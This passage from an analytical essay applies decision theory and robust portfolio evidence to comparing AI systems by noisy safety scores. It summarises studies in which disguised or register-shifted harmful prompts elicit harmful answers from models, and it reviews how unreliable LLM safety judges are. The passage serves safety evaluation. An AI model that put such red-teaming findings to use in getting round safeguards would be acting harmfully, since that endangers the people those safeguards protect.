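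With just two systems, minimax regret always picks the one with the lower measured rate, because both have the same penalty. With three or more, it may pick a different one. Suppose the measured rates are 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%, the error sizes are 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0 points, and the errors are independent. The maximum regrets are then 2.63, 2.14 and 3.03 points, so minimax regret picks the second system.

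A box is a poor uncertainty set for regret. It penalises traffic splits as fully shared error would, but it also allows one system's error to be r while another's is −r, which is the opposite of shared error. With r = 1, it gives B a maximum regret of 2.4 points. A set of only shared errors would be a line along which every harm rate moves by the same amount, and B's regret would be its measured gap of 0.4 points. Khosravi and Huo's two-solve test uses a box, so it adds up the possible errors of the two models it compares even if one judge graded both, which makes it too cautious when much of the error is shared.

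A buyer can use regret to set a relative standard but not an acceptance threshold, because regret is the same for true harm rates of 2.0%, 2.4% and 2.5% as for 12.0%, 12.4% and 12.5%. Khosravi and Huo show that if a buyer takes the cheapest model within a fixed margin of the best one, an error common to all the models doesn't change that choice either.

The buyer could add rejection as a fourth option with a fixed harm rate of 3.2%. The shared error then matters again, because it affects the three systems but not rejection. With independent errors, minimax regret still picks A, even though A's worst-case harm rate is 4.0%. Rejection has a maximum regret of 3.2 points, since A might have been harmless. Minimax regret treats a missed improvement as equally bad as the same amount of extra harm, but a buyer sets a threshold because they consider the extra harm worse.

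The buyer therefore needs a separate threshold test that includes the whole error, and can then compare the systems that pass. In the example, only B passes this test under the ellipsoid, so no comparison is needed.

### The optimizer's curse

For harm rates, the optimizer's curse means that the lowest score on a menu is usually too low. James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the effect that name in 2006, and Ben-Haim gives a short proof for scores that are each right on average. Let p be the system with the lowest measured rate and b the one with the lowest true rate. Then

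hₚ − mₚ ≥ h_b − mₚ ≥ h_b − m_b

The first step holds because no system has a lower true rate than b, and the second because no system has a lower measured rate than p. The last expression averages zero because testing doesn't affect which system is truly safest. On average, then, the true harm rate of the system the buyer picks is at least as high as its measured rate.

The optimizer's curse is largest when the systems are equally good, and it grows with the number of systems compared. It shrinks as the true rates move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the mistake to the original simulation. For three options with independent errors and true values one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. The best option is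 still chosen 73% of the time in that case, so the curse can be substantial even when the choice is usually right.

When errors differ in size, picking the lowest measured rate understates the true rate more for noisier systems. If A, B and C were equally safe and their errors were independent, A would have the lowest measured rate 42% of the time, and its score would then be about 0.89 points too low on average. B would have the lowest rate 29% of the time, with a score about 0.29 points too low. The ellipsoid's larger penalty on A partly allows for this, but the ball's equal penalty doesn't.

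Smith and Winkler also use an example with two equally good options to explain why correlation between errors reduces the curse. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, picking the higher estimate does not favour overestimates, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

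For normally distributed errors the size of the reduction follows from splitting each score. If the systems are equally good, with true rate h, the lowest score is h + s + min(dᵢ). Picking it exploits only the system-specific errors, which have standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). Writing aₙ for the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws,

average true rate minus measured rate = aₙσ√(1 − ρ) − average of s

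*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a more general version in which the candidates can also differ in quality. The table gives the first term, in standard deviations of the whole score error.

| Equally good systems | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |

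Shared error makes the choice between systems more reliable without making the chosen system's score more accurate. With three systems, an error size of one point and a correlation of 0.9, the winner's curse is only 0.27 points. But if the judge's leniency lowers every score by one point on average, the winner's true harm rate will be 1.27 points above its score.

Hu and Tang tested their model on LLMs that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better than the current version. The rewrites share some error because the same tasks and the same current version serve for all of them. The system-specific part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance, which would reduce the curse to between 66% and 77% of its size for independent errors. For 72 rewrites that the loops kept in the first round, the average overstatement of the gain was 9.1 points on 16 tasks, and the model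 gave 9.0. On 256 tasks it was 0.1, against 1.3 from the model. (The averages hide errors of several points for particular models and tasks.)

An acceptance threshold also creates a selection effect. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate that is truly one standard deviation worse than the threshold. It rarely passes, but when it does, its score is too favourable by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Correlation between systems' errors doesn't reduce this effect, because the threshold selects on the whole error, including any leniency the judge showed to every system.

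### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The buyer starts with a belief about the harm rates of systems of this kind and moves each score towards it, by more if the score is less reliable. Suppose the buyer expects rates around 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, A's estimate moves from 2.0% to 2.80%, B's from 2.4% to 2.63% and C's from 2.5% to 2.70%. B comes first, as it did with the ellipsoid. Ben-Haim objects that the buyer may have no sound basis for this starting belief.

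Shared error makes this objection more serious. Hu and Tang's formula shrinks each system's distance from the group average according to the system-specific error, and the group average's distance from the prior expectation according to both kinds of error. Suppose three systems have measured rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, the buyer expected about 5%, and both the true rates and the system-specific errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Without shared error, the corrected rates are 3.5%, 4.0% and 4.5%. With a shared error that also has a standard deviation of one percentage point, they are 4.1%, 4.6% and 5.1%.

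The order and the gaps are the same in both cases, but with a threshold of 4%, two systems pass in the first case and none in the second. The scores provide little evidence about the shared error, so the decision to accept or reject depends heavily on what the buyer believed before the test.

The best correction also depends on whether the goal is to pick a good option or to value the chosen one accurately. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that these goals can require different corrections. For example, adding the same amount to every harm rate can't improve the pick, but it can make the winner's score more accurate.

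Another common remedy is to choose a winner on one set of data and evaluate it on another. This works if the only problem is luck in the first sample, but Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that it can fail when the estimates are biased. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could do better than a random one. Standard methods that relied on a predictive model still reported employment gains of about 60%.

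Their examples concern decisions tailored to individuals. For a simple choice among a few options, they note that ordinary averages are unbiased and the problem doesn't arise. A judge that favours one system makes that system's average biased. If systems A and B both have a true harm rate of 3% and the judge understates A's by one percentage point, A will tend to win the first test, and retesting it will again give about 2%, however many fresh tasks are used.

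## Simulations and market tests of robust portfolios

Researchers in finance can test whether robust optimisation helps, because every portfolio soon earns a return that they can compare with the forecast. In most tests, robust portfolios do better than plain optimised ones. Their advantage over equal weights or other simple remedies is smaller, and it is often hard to tell whether it comes from the robust part of the method.

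### How estimation errors damage portfolios

Michaud complained that optimisers put too much money into assets with a high ratio of estimated return to estimated variance, which are the most likely to have large estimation errors. *Incorporating Estimation Errors into Portfolio Selection* (Ceria and Stubbs, 2006) illustrates how much a small error can change a portfolio. An investor splits money between two assets with true expected returns of 2.48% and 2.42%, and can't stray too far from a benchmark that holds half of each. The optimiser puts 83% in the first asset if the analyst estimates returns of 2.5% and 2.4%, but only 17% if the estimates are swapped. The swap reverses the portfolio's weights but lowers its expected return by only about 0.04 percentage points, because the assets are almost equally good.

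Constraints can make the weights more sensitive to changes in the estimates. When Ceria and Stubbs dropped the requirement that the weights add up to one, the same change in the estimates moved the first asset's weight only from 53% to 55%.

They also simulated returns for a more realistic set of assets and calculated the best return available at each level of risk. At most levels of risk, the investor's estimated returns were much higher than the returns of even the best portfolios. The portfolios the investor chose earned far less than the best ones. Limiting each holding to within three percentage points of a benchmark did not remove either gap.

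Most of this damage comes from errors in expected returns. Chopra and Ziemba (1993) estimated that these errors cost investors about ten times as much as errors in variances and covariances. *A practical guide to robust portfolio optimization* (Yin, Perchet and Soupé, 2019) uses this figure to justify treating the covariances as known. Means are also harder to estimate. If an asset's annual return has a standard deviation of 20%, an estimate of that standard deviation from ten years of monthly data has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with the 6.3 points calculated earlier for the mean. (Both figures assume independent returns, and the 1.3-point figure also assumes that returns are normally distributed.) Recording prices more often improves the estimate of the standard deviation but not that of the mean.

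### Why minimum-CVaR portfolios are fragile

An investor who minimises CVaR also has to estimate the tail of the distribution. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, simulated portfolios of five US stock indices, with means and covariances taken from 299 months of real returns. In one simulated market, returns were normal. In two others, each month had a 5% chance of a shock that hit every index at once, with losses drawn from an exponential tail in one market and a power-law tail in the other. For each market, they generated 50 histories at each of several lengths and found the portfolios with the lowest estimated CVaR and the lowest estimated variance.

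The table gives the range of monthly 99% CVaR over the 50 runs, as a percentage of the money invested. The last column is what the investor would have calculated from the data.

| Market and months of data | True CVaR, minimum-variance portfolio | True CVaR, minimum-CVaR portfolio | Estimated CVaR, minimum-CVaR portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 50 | 4.7–5.6 | 4.7–7.2 | 1.7–3.8 |
| Normal, 400 | 4.6–4.7 | 4.6–5.6 | 3.8–5.0 |
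| Exponential shocks, 50 | 23.0–23.9 | 22.0–111.2 | 1.9–47.1 |
| Exponential shocks, 400 | 23.4–23.8 | 21.9–28.8 | 12.4–34.4 |
| Power-law shocks, 50 | 9.9–21.5 | 10.4–27.6 | 2.6–6.9 |
| Power-law shocks, 400 | 9.8–15.8 | 9.9–11.8 | 5.6–9.5 |

With 50 months of data, the estimated 99% CVaR is simply the largest loss in the sample, so the optimiser looks for weights that would have made that one loss small. About 8% of 50-month histories contain no shock at all. (Losses above 100% are possible because the investor can short some indices to buy more of others.)

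In the normal and exponential markets, investors who wanted a low CVaR were usually better off minimising variance than CVaR itself. In the power-law market, however, with 400 months of data, the minimum-CVaR portfolios had a narrower range of true CVaR than the minimum-variance ones. Hu proves that the sampling error of an optimised mean-variance portfolio depends on the first four moments of returns. The fourth moment is infinite in this market, so variance is also hard to estimate. Lim and colleagues regard 50 months as the realistic case, because risk managers rarely use data more than five years old.

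They also tested how much knowing the true means would help. In the normal market, with 50 months of data and an expected return of 0.4% a month, minimum-variance portfolios had true CVaRs of 4.7% to 22.1% when the investor estimated the means, and 6.1% to 6.9% when the investor knew them. For minimum-CVaR portfolios, knowing the means narrowed the range from 4.9% to 21.5% down to 6.2% to 9.4%. This agrees with Chopra and Ziemba's ranking of the errors. But in the exponential market, investors who knew the true means still had true CVaRs of 27% to 106% when they minimised CVaR, compared with 27% to 30% when they minimised variance.

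### The equal-weight benchmark

Putting the same amount into every asset requires no estimates, so it avoids all these errors. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), compared this equal weighting with 14 models on seven sets of market data. The models included plain mean-variance optimisation and many extensions designed to reduce estimation error. None was consistently better than equal weighting on the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return an investor would accept instead) or the amount of trading.

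They also calculated that, with 25 assets and figures typical of the US stock market, mean-variance optimisation and its extensions needed about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal weights. With 50 assets, the methods needed about 6,000 months (500 years).

A two-asset example helps explain why the periods are so long. Suppose both assets' returns have a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.5. The yearly difference between the returns then has a standard deviation of 20% too. If the true expected returns differ by two percentage points, the average difference takes 400 years to reach two standard errors. If they differ by ten points, it takes 16 years. Equal weights are therefore hardest to beat when the assets have similar expected returns, which is also when equal weighting loses the least expected return.

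The choice of dataset also affects these comparisons. Bowei Li found that Markowitz-style rules significantly beat equal weights in no more than 10% of datasets, and that most of the rules did worse than equal weights overall. Li attributes this discrepancy to sample selection bias, which can make a rule look good because of the data researchers happened to test it on.

Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan show that the benefit an investor gets from an optimised portfolio varies greatly from one sample to another. They score strategies on both the average benefit and its variability, and neither the mean-variance nor the minimum-variance portfolio scores best. Strategies designed for this score do better than portfolios that ignore estimation error.

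### Market tests of robust methods

Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, tested a strategy of choosing the portfolio that does best under the worst expected returns in a plausible range. On eight international stock indices, the portfolio's weights changed less over time than those of ordinary mean-variance and Bayesian portfolios, and it performed better on new data.

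Yin and colleagues report that robust portfolios outperformed plain mean-variance ones on new data in studies by Ceria and Stubbs and later by Santos (2010). *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (Georgantas, 2018) compared five robust models with their standard versions on US data from 2005 to 2016, including the 2008 crisis. Three of the models used variance, one used CVaR, and one used the omega ratio, which compares expected gains with expected losses. The robust versions did better on most measures, although Georgantas notes that no dominant conclusion had emerged from earlier tests.

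The main comparison in these studies was usually with the same model without robustness. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Learning for High-dimensional Mean-variance Portfolio*, also included an equally weighted portfolio. They used daily returns on the 100 or 200 largest stocks in the S&P 500 and tracked each portfolio from 2000 to 2019. Each rebalancing used only data from the previous 125 or 250 trading days. The table shows their daily Sharpe ratios for monthly rebalancing, converted to annual ones.

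| Strategy | 100 stocks, 125 days | 100 stocks, 250 days | 200 stocks, 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' robust portfolio | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Blanchet and colleagues' robust portfolio | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Equal weights | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Plain mean-variance | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Mean-variance with a penalty on ‖w‖₁ | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Mean-variance with a factor model | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

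Blanchet and colleagues' portfolio outperformed plain mean-variance when data were scarce relative to the number of stocks, but did worse with 100 stocks and 250 days of data. Its Sharpe ratio was almost the same as that of an equal-weight portfolio, but its volatility was 11% to 18% lower.

The most likely cause is the radius, δ. In simulations with 200 days of data, Wu and colleagues compared the radius that Blanchet's procedure estimated with the one it would have given if the true means and covariances were known. The median estimate was 7.7 times too large for 30 stocks and 32 times too large for 100. Since the penalty is proportional to √δ, it was about 2.8 and 5.7 times too strong, respectively. Too strong a penalty pulls the portfolio towards an even split, as in the theorem on equal weights.

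This mattered much more in the market than the simulations suggested. With 100 simulated stocks, the same method was about a third as volatile as equal weights, even with the inflated radius.

Wu and colleagues' method applies the uncertainty set only to a few factors that drive most of the stocks, so there is much less to estimate. In the test with 100 stocks and 250 days, its portfolio had daily volatility of 0.82%, compared with 1.38% for equal weights, and was the only one to avoid a large fall in 2008. But a factor model without the robust part came close to its Sharpe ratio in two of the three columns. The method also allows a low expected return, so it mainly reduces risk. Wu and colleagues did not test a minimum-variance portfolio based on the same factor model, which would have shown how much the robustness added.

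Recent evidence for CVaR is more limited. *Robust bi-objective mean-CVaR portfolio selection* (Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and Molho, 2026) compares robust and ordinary mean-CVaR portfolios of six US energy stocks. It estimates the weights from 12 or 24 months of returns and tests them on the volatile period after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The robust portfolios did better in every setting, and most of the differences in Sharpe ratio were statistically significant. The test covers less than three years and one industry, and Hitaj and colleagues describe it as an illustration rather than a full validation.

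Nakagawa, Abe and Kuroki (2023), in *Doubly Robust Mean-CVaR Portfolio*, report better results than existing strategies on benchmark and market data. Their method combines an ellipsoidal uncertainty set for mean returns with several CVaR levels, so the improvement could come from either change.

### Performance as the radius grows

In a simulation, researchers know the true distribution and can calculate exactly how good each portfolio is. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, did this for portfolios that balance expected return against CVaR. In all their simulations, true performance improved as they increased the radius of the Wasserstein ball from zero to a critical value, then got worse. With a very large radius, the portfolios approached equal weights.

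They also measured how often the method's guarantee held, meaning the true result was no worse than the worst-case figure. This frequency rose steeply towards 100% near the critical radius. Once it was close to 100%, a larger radius only made the portfolio worse. An investor who wants a guarantee that almost never fails will therefore tend to choose too large a radius.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Expected Value Constraints* (2021) describes a similar experiment with ten simulated assets and 200 runs. The true expected return kept rising with the radius, probably because the portfolios had to meet a return target even in the worst case. A larger radius raises the estimated return needed to meet that target, so the investor has to choose assets with higher estimated returns, which are probably riskier. Making a constraint robust can therefore push a portfolio in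 the opposite direction from making the objective robust.

### The shrinkage objection

A simpler remedy for noisy estimates is to shrink them towards a common value, as Smith and Winkler's correction does. In *Can robust portfolio optimisation help to build better portfolios?* (2007), Scherer asks whether robust optimisation improves on this. The chapter *Robust Portfolio Optimisation and Estimation Error* concludes that robust optimisation is equivalent to Bayesian shrinkage and offers "no marginal value" beyond it.

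The argument is easiest to follow when the ellipsoid has the same shape as the return covariance, as it does when the estimates are averages of n past returns. Suppose the investor maximises the worst-case return minus λ/2 times the variance, with weights that add up to one and can be negative. At the best portfolio, the effect of the penalty is the same as raising λ to

λ′ = λ + κ/(√n·σ)

where σ is the portfolio's standard deviation. The solution is then a weighted average of two standard portfolios, with a share λ/λ′ in the ordinary mean-variance portfolio and the rest in the minimum-variance portfolio.

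For example, with λ = 4, κ = 2, 120 months of data and a monthly standard deviation of 4%, λ′ is about 8.6. The robust investor puts 47% in the mean-variance portfolio and 53% in the minimum-variance one. An investor could hold exactly the same assets without robust optimisation by moving every estimated mean 53% of the way towards the minimum-variance portfolio's estimated return. Jorion proposed shrinkage towards that target in 1985.

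Hitaj and colleagues' test also uses an ellipsoid with the shape of the return covariance, so each robust portfolio is identical to an ordinary mean-CVaR portfolio with more weight on risk. The multipliers they report imply that a robust investor who gives CVaR a weight of 0.2 (and expected return 0.8) holds the same portfolio as an ordinary investor who gives CVaR about 0.26. Their results therefore suggest that more risk aversion would have helped in that period, but they can't show that robust optimisation is the best way to get it.

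A small example in Ceria and Stubbs's paper has a similar weakness. The true returns of its two assets lie between two extremes, 2.5% and 2.4% at one end and 2.2% and 2.7% at the other. The portfolio that favours the first asset can beat the other by at most 0.07 percentage points but trail it by as much as 0.33, so Ceria and Stubbs prefer the other. An ordinary optimiser that used the midpoint of the range, 2.35% and 2.55%, would make the same choice.

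### Replies to the objection

One reply is that estimation errors rarely have the same shape as the return covariance. Ceria and Stubbs point out that fund managers usually forecast returns separately from their risk model, so forecast errors can follow quite a different pattern from the covariance. Raising λ can't account for that difference.

Yin and colleagues, who work at the asset manager BNP Paribas, recommend a diagonal error matrix, which contains the assets' variances and treats the errors in their estimated means as uncorrelated. They are concerned about pairs of highly correlated assets, where a small difference in estimated return can lead an optimiser to buy a lot of one and short the other.

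Suppose two assets have the same volatility, a correlation of 0.95, and Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.4. With λ = 1 and cash allowed, ordinary optimisation gives positions in the ratio 1.23 to −0.77. An ellipsoid shaped like the return covariance shrinks both positions but leaves their ratio unchanged. The diagonal matrix effectively multiplies the correlation by λ/(λ + c), where c is κ divided by √(w'Ωw). If κ is about 0.23, the effective correlation falls to about 0.48, and the investor holds both assets long in a ratio of roughly two to one.

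This counters the claim that robust portfolios always mix the same two standard portfolios. But it is still a kind of shrinkage, applied to the correlations instead of the means, and an investor could shrink the correlations directly.

Another variation requires the errors to offset each other, so that if some estimates are too high, others must be too low. *Robust portfolio selection problems* presents this as a remedy for excessive conservatism. The worst case is less pessimistic because the estimates can't all be too high at once, but the weights can be closer to equal. In the earlier two-asset example, with estimated returns of 10% and 4%, an ordinary round ball with a radius of two points gives asset A 79%, while the same ball with offsetting errors gives it 70%. With offsetting errors, the split becomes equal at a radius of 4.2 points.

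Despite Scherer's objection, robust optimisation is still useful for translating a belief about errors into a particular kind and amount of shrinkage, if the investor knows the shape and size of the errors. Otherwise, choosing κ is no easier than choosing how far to shrink.

### Choosing the radius from realised returns

Investors can test different radii because a new return arrives every day or month. They can fit portfolios with several radii on past data, record what each earns over the following month, and repeat. Wu and colleagues' market test did this and exposed the weakness of a radius that had looked reasonable in theory and simulations.

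Many other tests made less use of this opportunity. Hitaj and colleagues fixed their radius at 0.1. Yin and colleagues criticise Santos, and Ceria and Stubbs, for trying κ = 1, 3, 5 and 7 without justifying these values. Iyengar and Goldfarb tried confidence levels from 1% to 99% on real data, concluded that the right level was unknown in advance, and suggested adjusting it over time. Reporting results for a range of radii is useful, but the radius that did best in hindsight will usually look better than it is, for the same reason that the AI system with the best noisy safety score usually looks safer than it is.

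Yin and colleagues instead use Sharpe ratios to set κ and derive an upper limit for it. With their diagonal matrix and the option of holding cash, an investor holds no risky assets once κ reaches the square root of the sum of the squared Sharpe ratios. For four assets, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, the limit is 0.6.

Performance also depends on what the investor tunes for. Wu and colleagues chose the ‖w‖₁ penalty to minimise risk, using cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The resulting portfolios had low volatility, but their Sharpe ratios were below those of equal weights in five of six comparisons across weekly and monthly rebalancing.

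Even long records measure the difference between two strategies imprecisely. Over T years, the difference between their annual Sharpe ratios has a standard error of roughly √(2(1 − ρ)/T), where ρ is the correlation between their returns. If ρ is 0.8, the standard error over 20 years is 0.14. The 0.29 gap in Sharpe ratio between Wu and colleagues' portfolio and an equally weighted one (100 stocks, 250 days) would then be about two standard errors. Portfolios built with similar radii are more alike, and their returns might have a correlation of 0.95. If one's true Sharpe ratio were 0.1 higher, it would take about 40 years for the difference to reach two standard errors. Markets also change over such periods, and in Hitaj and colleagues' test, portfolios did better when the estimation period resembled the test period.

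The findings differ in how much they depend on long histories and on weights that can take any value.

| Finding | Role of long histories | Role of continuous weights |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisers favour overestimated options | The effect is worst when the history is short | None: it also affects a single pick |
| Minimum-CVaR portfolios are unreliable | More data help, but slowly | Shorting makes the largest errors much worse |
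| Optimisation needs 3,000 months to beat equal weights | Essential | Essential: the benchmark is itself a split |
| Performance peaks at a critical radius | Needed to find the peak in a real market | Essential: the radius works by shifting the weights |
| A diagonal error matrix prevents extreme positions | None | Essential: it changes how correlated assets are combined |

Only return estimates require centuries of data. To separate AI systems with harm rates of 2% and 3% by two standard errors, an evaluator needs about 1,950 independent tasks per system, provided the grader makes no mistakes. But without a reliable record of realised harm, the evaluator can't tune the radius of the uncertainty set as investors do.

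There may be no critical radius for a buyer who picks one system, because the size of a norm ball doesn't affect which system looks safest.

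## Measurement studies of AI safety scores

Without a record of realised harm, a buyer of AI systems has to estimate the size and shape of the uncertainty set from studies of the scores. Researchers can measure random errors well and disagreement between judges fairly well, but they know much less about errors that all judges share.

### Sampling error

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, tested ten leading models on harmful requests specific to ten countries, each in the local language. Each country has 150 requests in three disguised versions, which makes 450 prompts, and an LLM judge decides whether each answer is harmful. On the US prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 had a harm rate of 4.0%, or 18 harmful answers. If the 450 results were independent, the standard error would be

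√(0.04 × 0.96/450) = 0.92 percentage points

But three versions of one request are likely to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two versions is r, the standard formula for clustered samples multiplies the variance by 1 + 2r. Assuming r = 0.5, the standard error is 1.31 points and the 95% range for the harm rate is 1.4% to 6.6%.

Grok 4.20 had a harm rate of 3.1% on the same prompts, so it looked slightly safer than Claude. The gap of 0.9 points is less than one standard error, even if all the results are independent. But in Spain, Grok's harm rate was 48.2% and Claude's was 4.2%. Testing more US prompts would have made the US comparison more precise, but it would not have shown a Spanish buyer how much the two models differ in Spain.

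The wording of the prompts can matter as much as their number. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, gave 18 models 879 prompts in Bengali and English. Models gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 63.3% of the prompts written like a formal Bengali newspaper report and 45.8% of those written like a casual message. The definition of harm matters even more. Over all the prompts, the harm rate is 53.6% if partly harmful answers count and 14.7% if they don't. If the 15,822 answers are independent, the sampling error of the overall rate is only about 0.4 points, far smaller than the effect of either the wording or the definition.

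The way researchers collect prompts can also favour some systems. Choi and colleagues kept attacks that had already worked on one of three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, and warn that this may affect the tested models differently. If attacks transfer best between models from the same company, the test is harder on OpenAI's and Google's models than on the rest, and adding more prompts collected this way would not correct the bias.

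A low harm rate can also mean that a model didn't understand the question. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave harmful answers to only 8.0% of the French prompts, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

### Harms too rare for an ordinary test

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests, a test that samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%, which is 60 times the true rate.

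Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such harms by giving five small open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took a single answer to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

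| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The last column counts every request that got at least one harmful answer, even if the other 9,999 were safe, so it is not a harm rate. But it does show that a single answer is weak evidence of a model's safety. The number of answers sampled can also change the ranking. The larger Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5 with few samples per request, but more after 1,000.

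Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to wrongly flag an answer. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. For rare harms, the judge's false-flag rate therefore needs to be well below the harm rate, and much lower than the 2% or 4% in the earlier examples.

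Angell and colleagues reduce the sampling cost with importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They then sample k answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated harm probability = (1/k) × the sum of h(x)·p(x)/q(x)

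Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 samples, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues mix the unsafe version with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few words, to keep the weights from varying too much. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

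The method needs access to a model's activations and output probabilities, which the developer has but the buyer of a closed model usually doesn't. Its estimates are also precise but narrow in scope. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so they fit a statistical model of extremes to the tested requests to predict the risk from untested ones.

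### How far judges agree

Choi and colleagues compared their main judge, GPT-5.2, with human labels on 700 answers from seven countries. The two agreed on 82.9% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66.

Two people do not agree with each other much more than a judge agrees with a person, and sometimes they agree less. In Islam and colleagues' study, the kappa on a yes-or-no scale was 0.666 between the judge and the main human annotator, and 0.586 between two native speakers. When the annotators also had to separate partly harmful answers from fully harmful ones and sort refusals, their kappa fell to 0.286.

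The same agreement rate can go with different errors in the measured harm rate, because misses and false flags offset each other. GPT-5.2 and the humans disagreed on 17.1% of answers. If half of those disagreements had been misses and half false flags, the measured harm rate on that sample would have been exactly right. If they had all been misses, it would have been 17.1 points too low.

Agreement among judges also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six LLM judges on answers from one model, GPT-4o mini. Some answers dealt with violence, crime and similar subjects, while others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people. The judges rated each answer on six criteria, including whether it was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive.

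For the English answers on violence and crime, pairs of judges agreed about safety 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle several judges, was 0.60. For regulated advice, pairs agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, so their agreement was no better than chance.

One outlying judge can produce this pattern. Suppose five judges rate every answer safe and the sixth rates 80% of them unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges then always agree, and the other five agree 20% of the time, so average agreement is 73%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was such an outlier in the study. It rated most of the regulated advice unsafe because it held that an LLM shouldn't give such advice. A majority vote would override those ratings whether or not they were right.

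Consistency can be misleading too. As a judge, GPT-4o mini gave all of the regulated advice the same safety verdict in all six languages. That is perfect consistency, but it leaves no way to tell whether the judge can distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice. (It was also grading its own answers.)

Safety scores can still depend on the choice of judge when the judge is a specialised safety classifier. Islam and colleagues ran two such classifiers on the answers in their study and compared the verdicts with those of their main judge. The kappa was 0.667 for OpenAI's classifier but only 0.014 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. A buyer who switched from one classifier to the other could get a very different harm rate from the same answers.

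### Mistakes that more judges or more runs don't reveal

Several judges might correct each other's errors. Choi and colleagues had two more judges grade 500 of the human-labelled answers. Gemini 3 Flash differed from the human label on 19.7% and Qwen3.5 on 15.8%. If these differences were independent, both judges would differ from the human label on about 3% of answers.

The actual figure must be much higher, because the two judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.84) more than either agreed with the humans (0.59 and 0.69). If safe and unsafe labels were about equally common, as the other figures imply, the judges disagreed with each other on about 8% of answers. With yes-or-no labels, they disagree only when exactly one of them differs from the human. The judges differed from the human on 19.7% and 15.8% of answers, so both differed on about (19.7 + 15.8 − 8)/2 = 14% of answers.

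A majority vote of the three judges would therefore differ from the human label on at least 14% of answers, hardly fewer than Qwen3.5 does alone. Some of these disagreements may be human mistakes, since only one person labelled each answer.

Running a judge repeatedly doesn't reveal its consistent biases either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, ran 13 judges five times each with different random seeds. They gave the judges a standard definition of safety and two altered versions. Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. The other was stricter, and classed even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe.

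On requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts but should have changed more than 15%. Removing the definition hardly affected their accuracy, so the judges seem to have relied mostly on a boundary they had learned in training. They could follow the instructions in other settings. When Alloula and colleagues called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts.

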